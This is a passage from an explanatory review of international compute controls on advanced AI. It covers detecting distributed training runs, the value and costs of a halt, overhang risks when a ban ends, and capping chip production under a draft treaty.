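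Barnett thinks governments will recognize a point of no return only after passing it, because nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many or predict before training what a model will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends cheap measures that governments can take now without first deciding that they want a ban, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and encouraging small customers to rent cloud computing instead of buying hardware.

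### Training spread over many sites

Monitoring could fail even if algorithms stopped becoming more efficient. It works best when a large training run occupies one large building, but developers are finding ways to train a model across several places at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer divides the work among several clusters, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own machines. Large companies already link some of their data centres for training. Community projects have trained language models over the internet, but with far less compute than frontier runs use.

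A year-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s, whether they are in one site or many. In a single cluster, they would draw about 10 megawatts and occupy an industrial building that inspectors could look for. If they were spread across many smaller sites, inspectors would have to find the chips themselves. A decentralised run may also have no single operator whom a government can order to stop.

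As with inference, limits on buying chips should still work when the chips are spread out. Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant. They also see benefits in decentralised AI, which could make power less concentrated and let developers train on private data without collecting it.

The draft treaty limits the memory of unmonitored clusters partly to make distributed training harder. Barnett suggests that governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for signs of large hidden runs. Lowering the permitted size would make inspections more intrusive, and capable adversaries might evade the internet providers' checks. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. Better algorithms would speed this up. If software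 progress cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, a run that takes 8,000 H100s today would take about 300 in three years, and that many would be much easier to buy without attracting attention.

### What would the extra time be worth?

Carlsmith's best guess is that a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. A halt of several decades looks much less likely, because governments would find it very hard to stop algorithmic research.

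Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that it could take decades of research to become confident that advanced AI is safe. They are also pessimistic about using the time a ban provides to build defences, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues, and Sastry and colleagues, put more weight on defences. If they are right, even a short delay is valuable, because a vaccine factory or a repaired computer system remains useful after the controls fail.

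Carlsmith expects the first few years of a ban to be the most valuable, since researchers would begin with the easiest safety improvements. AI systems could do much of this research, but only if the agreement let them use a lot of compute. Some advocates of a halt would prefer to spend the time enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on safety. Carlsmith thinks most ways of doing this would take more than a decade, which is longer than controls on compute may last.

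Delay also has drawbacks. People who die during the halt miss whatever cures and longer lives safe ASI might have brought, and humanity remains exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1 percent. If safe ASI would eliminate both risks, another year of delay must reduce the risk from ASI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the second view and finds that a delay of more than a few years is rarely justified.

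An agreement also needs a way to end safely. Before a developer could resume large training runs, international inspectors would have to study its methods, and Carlsmith fears that the inspectors would leak them to rival governments. Secret projects could then use the leaked algorithms, which would shorten the time that the remaining controls stayed effective.

### Progress stored up during a halt

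Critics worry that a halt would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. The essay *Cruxes for overhang* describes an overhang as a situation in which developers could quickly increase their training compute if allowed. When a ban ended, they might jump to where they would have been without it, or resume at the old pace from where they stopped. The essay predicts something in between. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds that better chips, better algorithms and money can all accumulate during a halt. The model's parameters are partly arbitrary, so it shows how a halt could backfire but not how likely that is.

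A simple calculation suggests that the jump in effective compute when a ban ends depends on what the ban covers. Suppose a five-year ban applies only to large training runs, while each year chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and software becomes three times as efficient. When the ban ends, a developer with its old budget has about 1,300 times its old effective compute. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, that is almost three years of progress at once. If the ban also stops chips from improving and holds software progress to 20 percent a year, the jump is only about 2.5-fold, or four to five months of progress. The research limits that make a halt last longer would therefore also make its end less abrupt.

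*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found that sudden catch-up after a pause is uncommon, which is somewhat reassuring. It happened to some extent with land speed records, though the gains didn't last, and something similar may have happened with the US Navy between the world wars. But when work on a technology stops, people usually stop improving its components too, whereas AI chips would keep improving under a narrow ban because companies would still want them to run existing models.

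The number of chips matters as well as their quality. If factories kept producing them for permitted uses, a country that left the agreement could immediately use a much larger stock for training. The draft would therefore let the United States and China cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose access to today's AI models and they think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.
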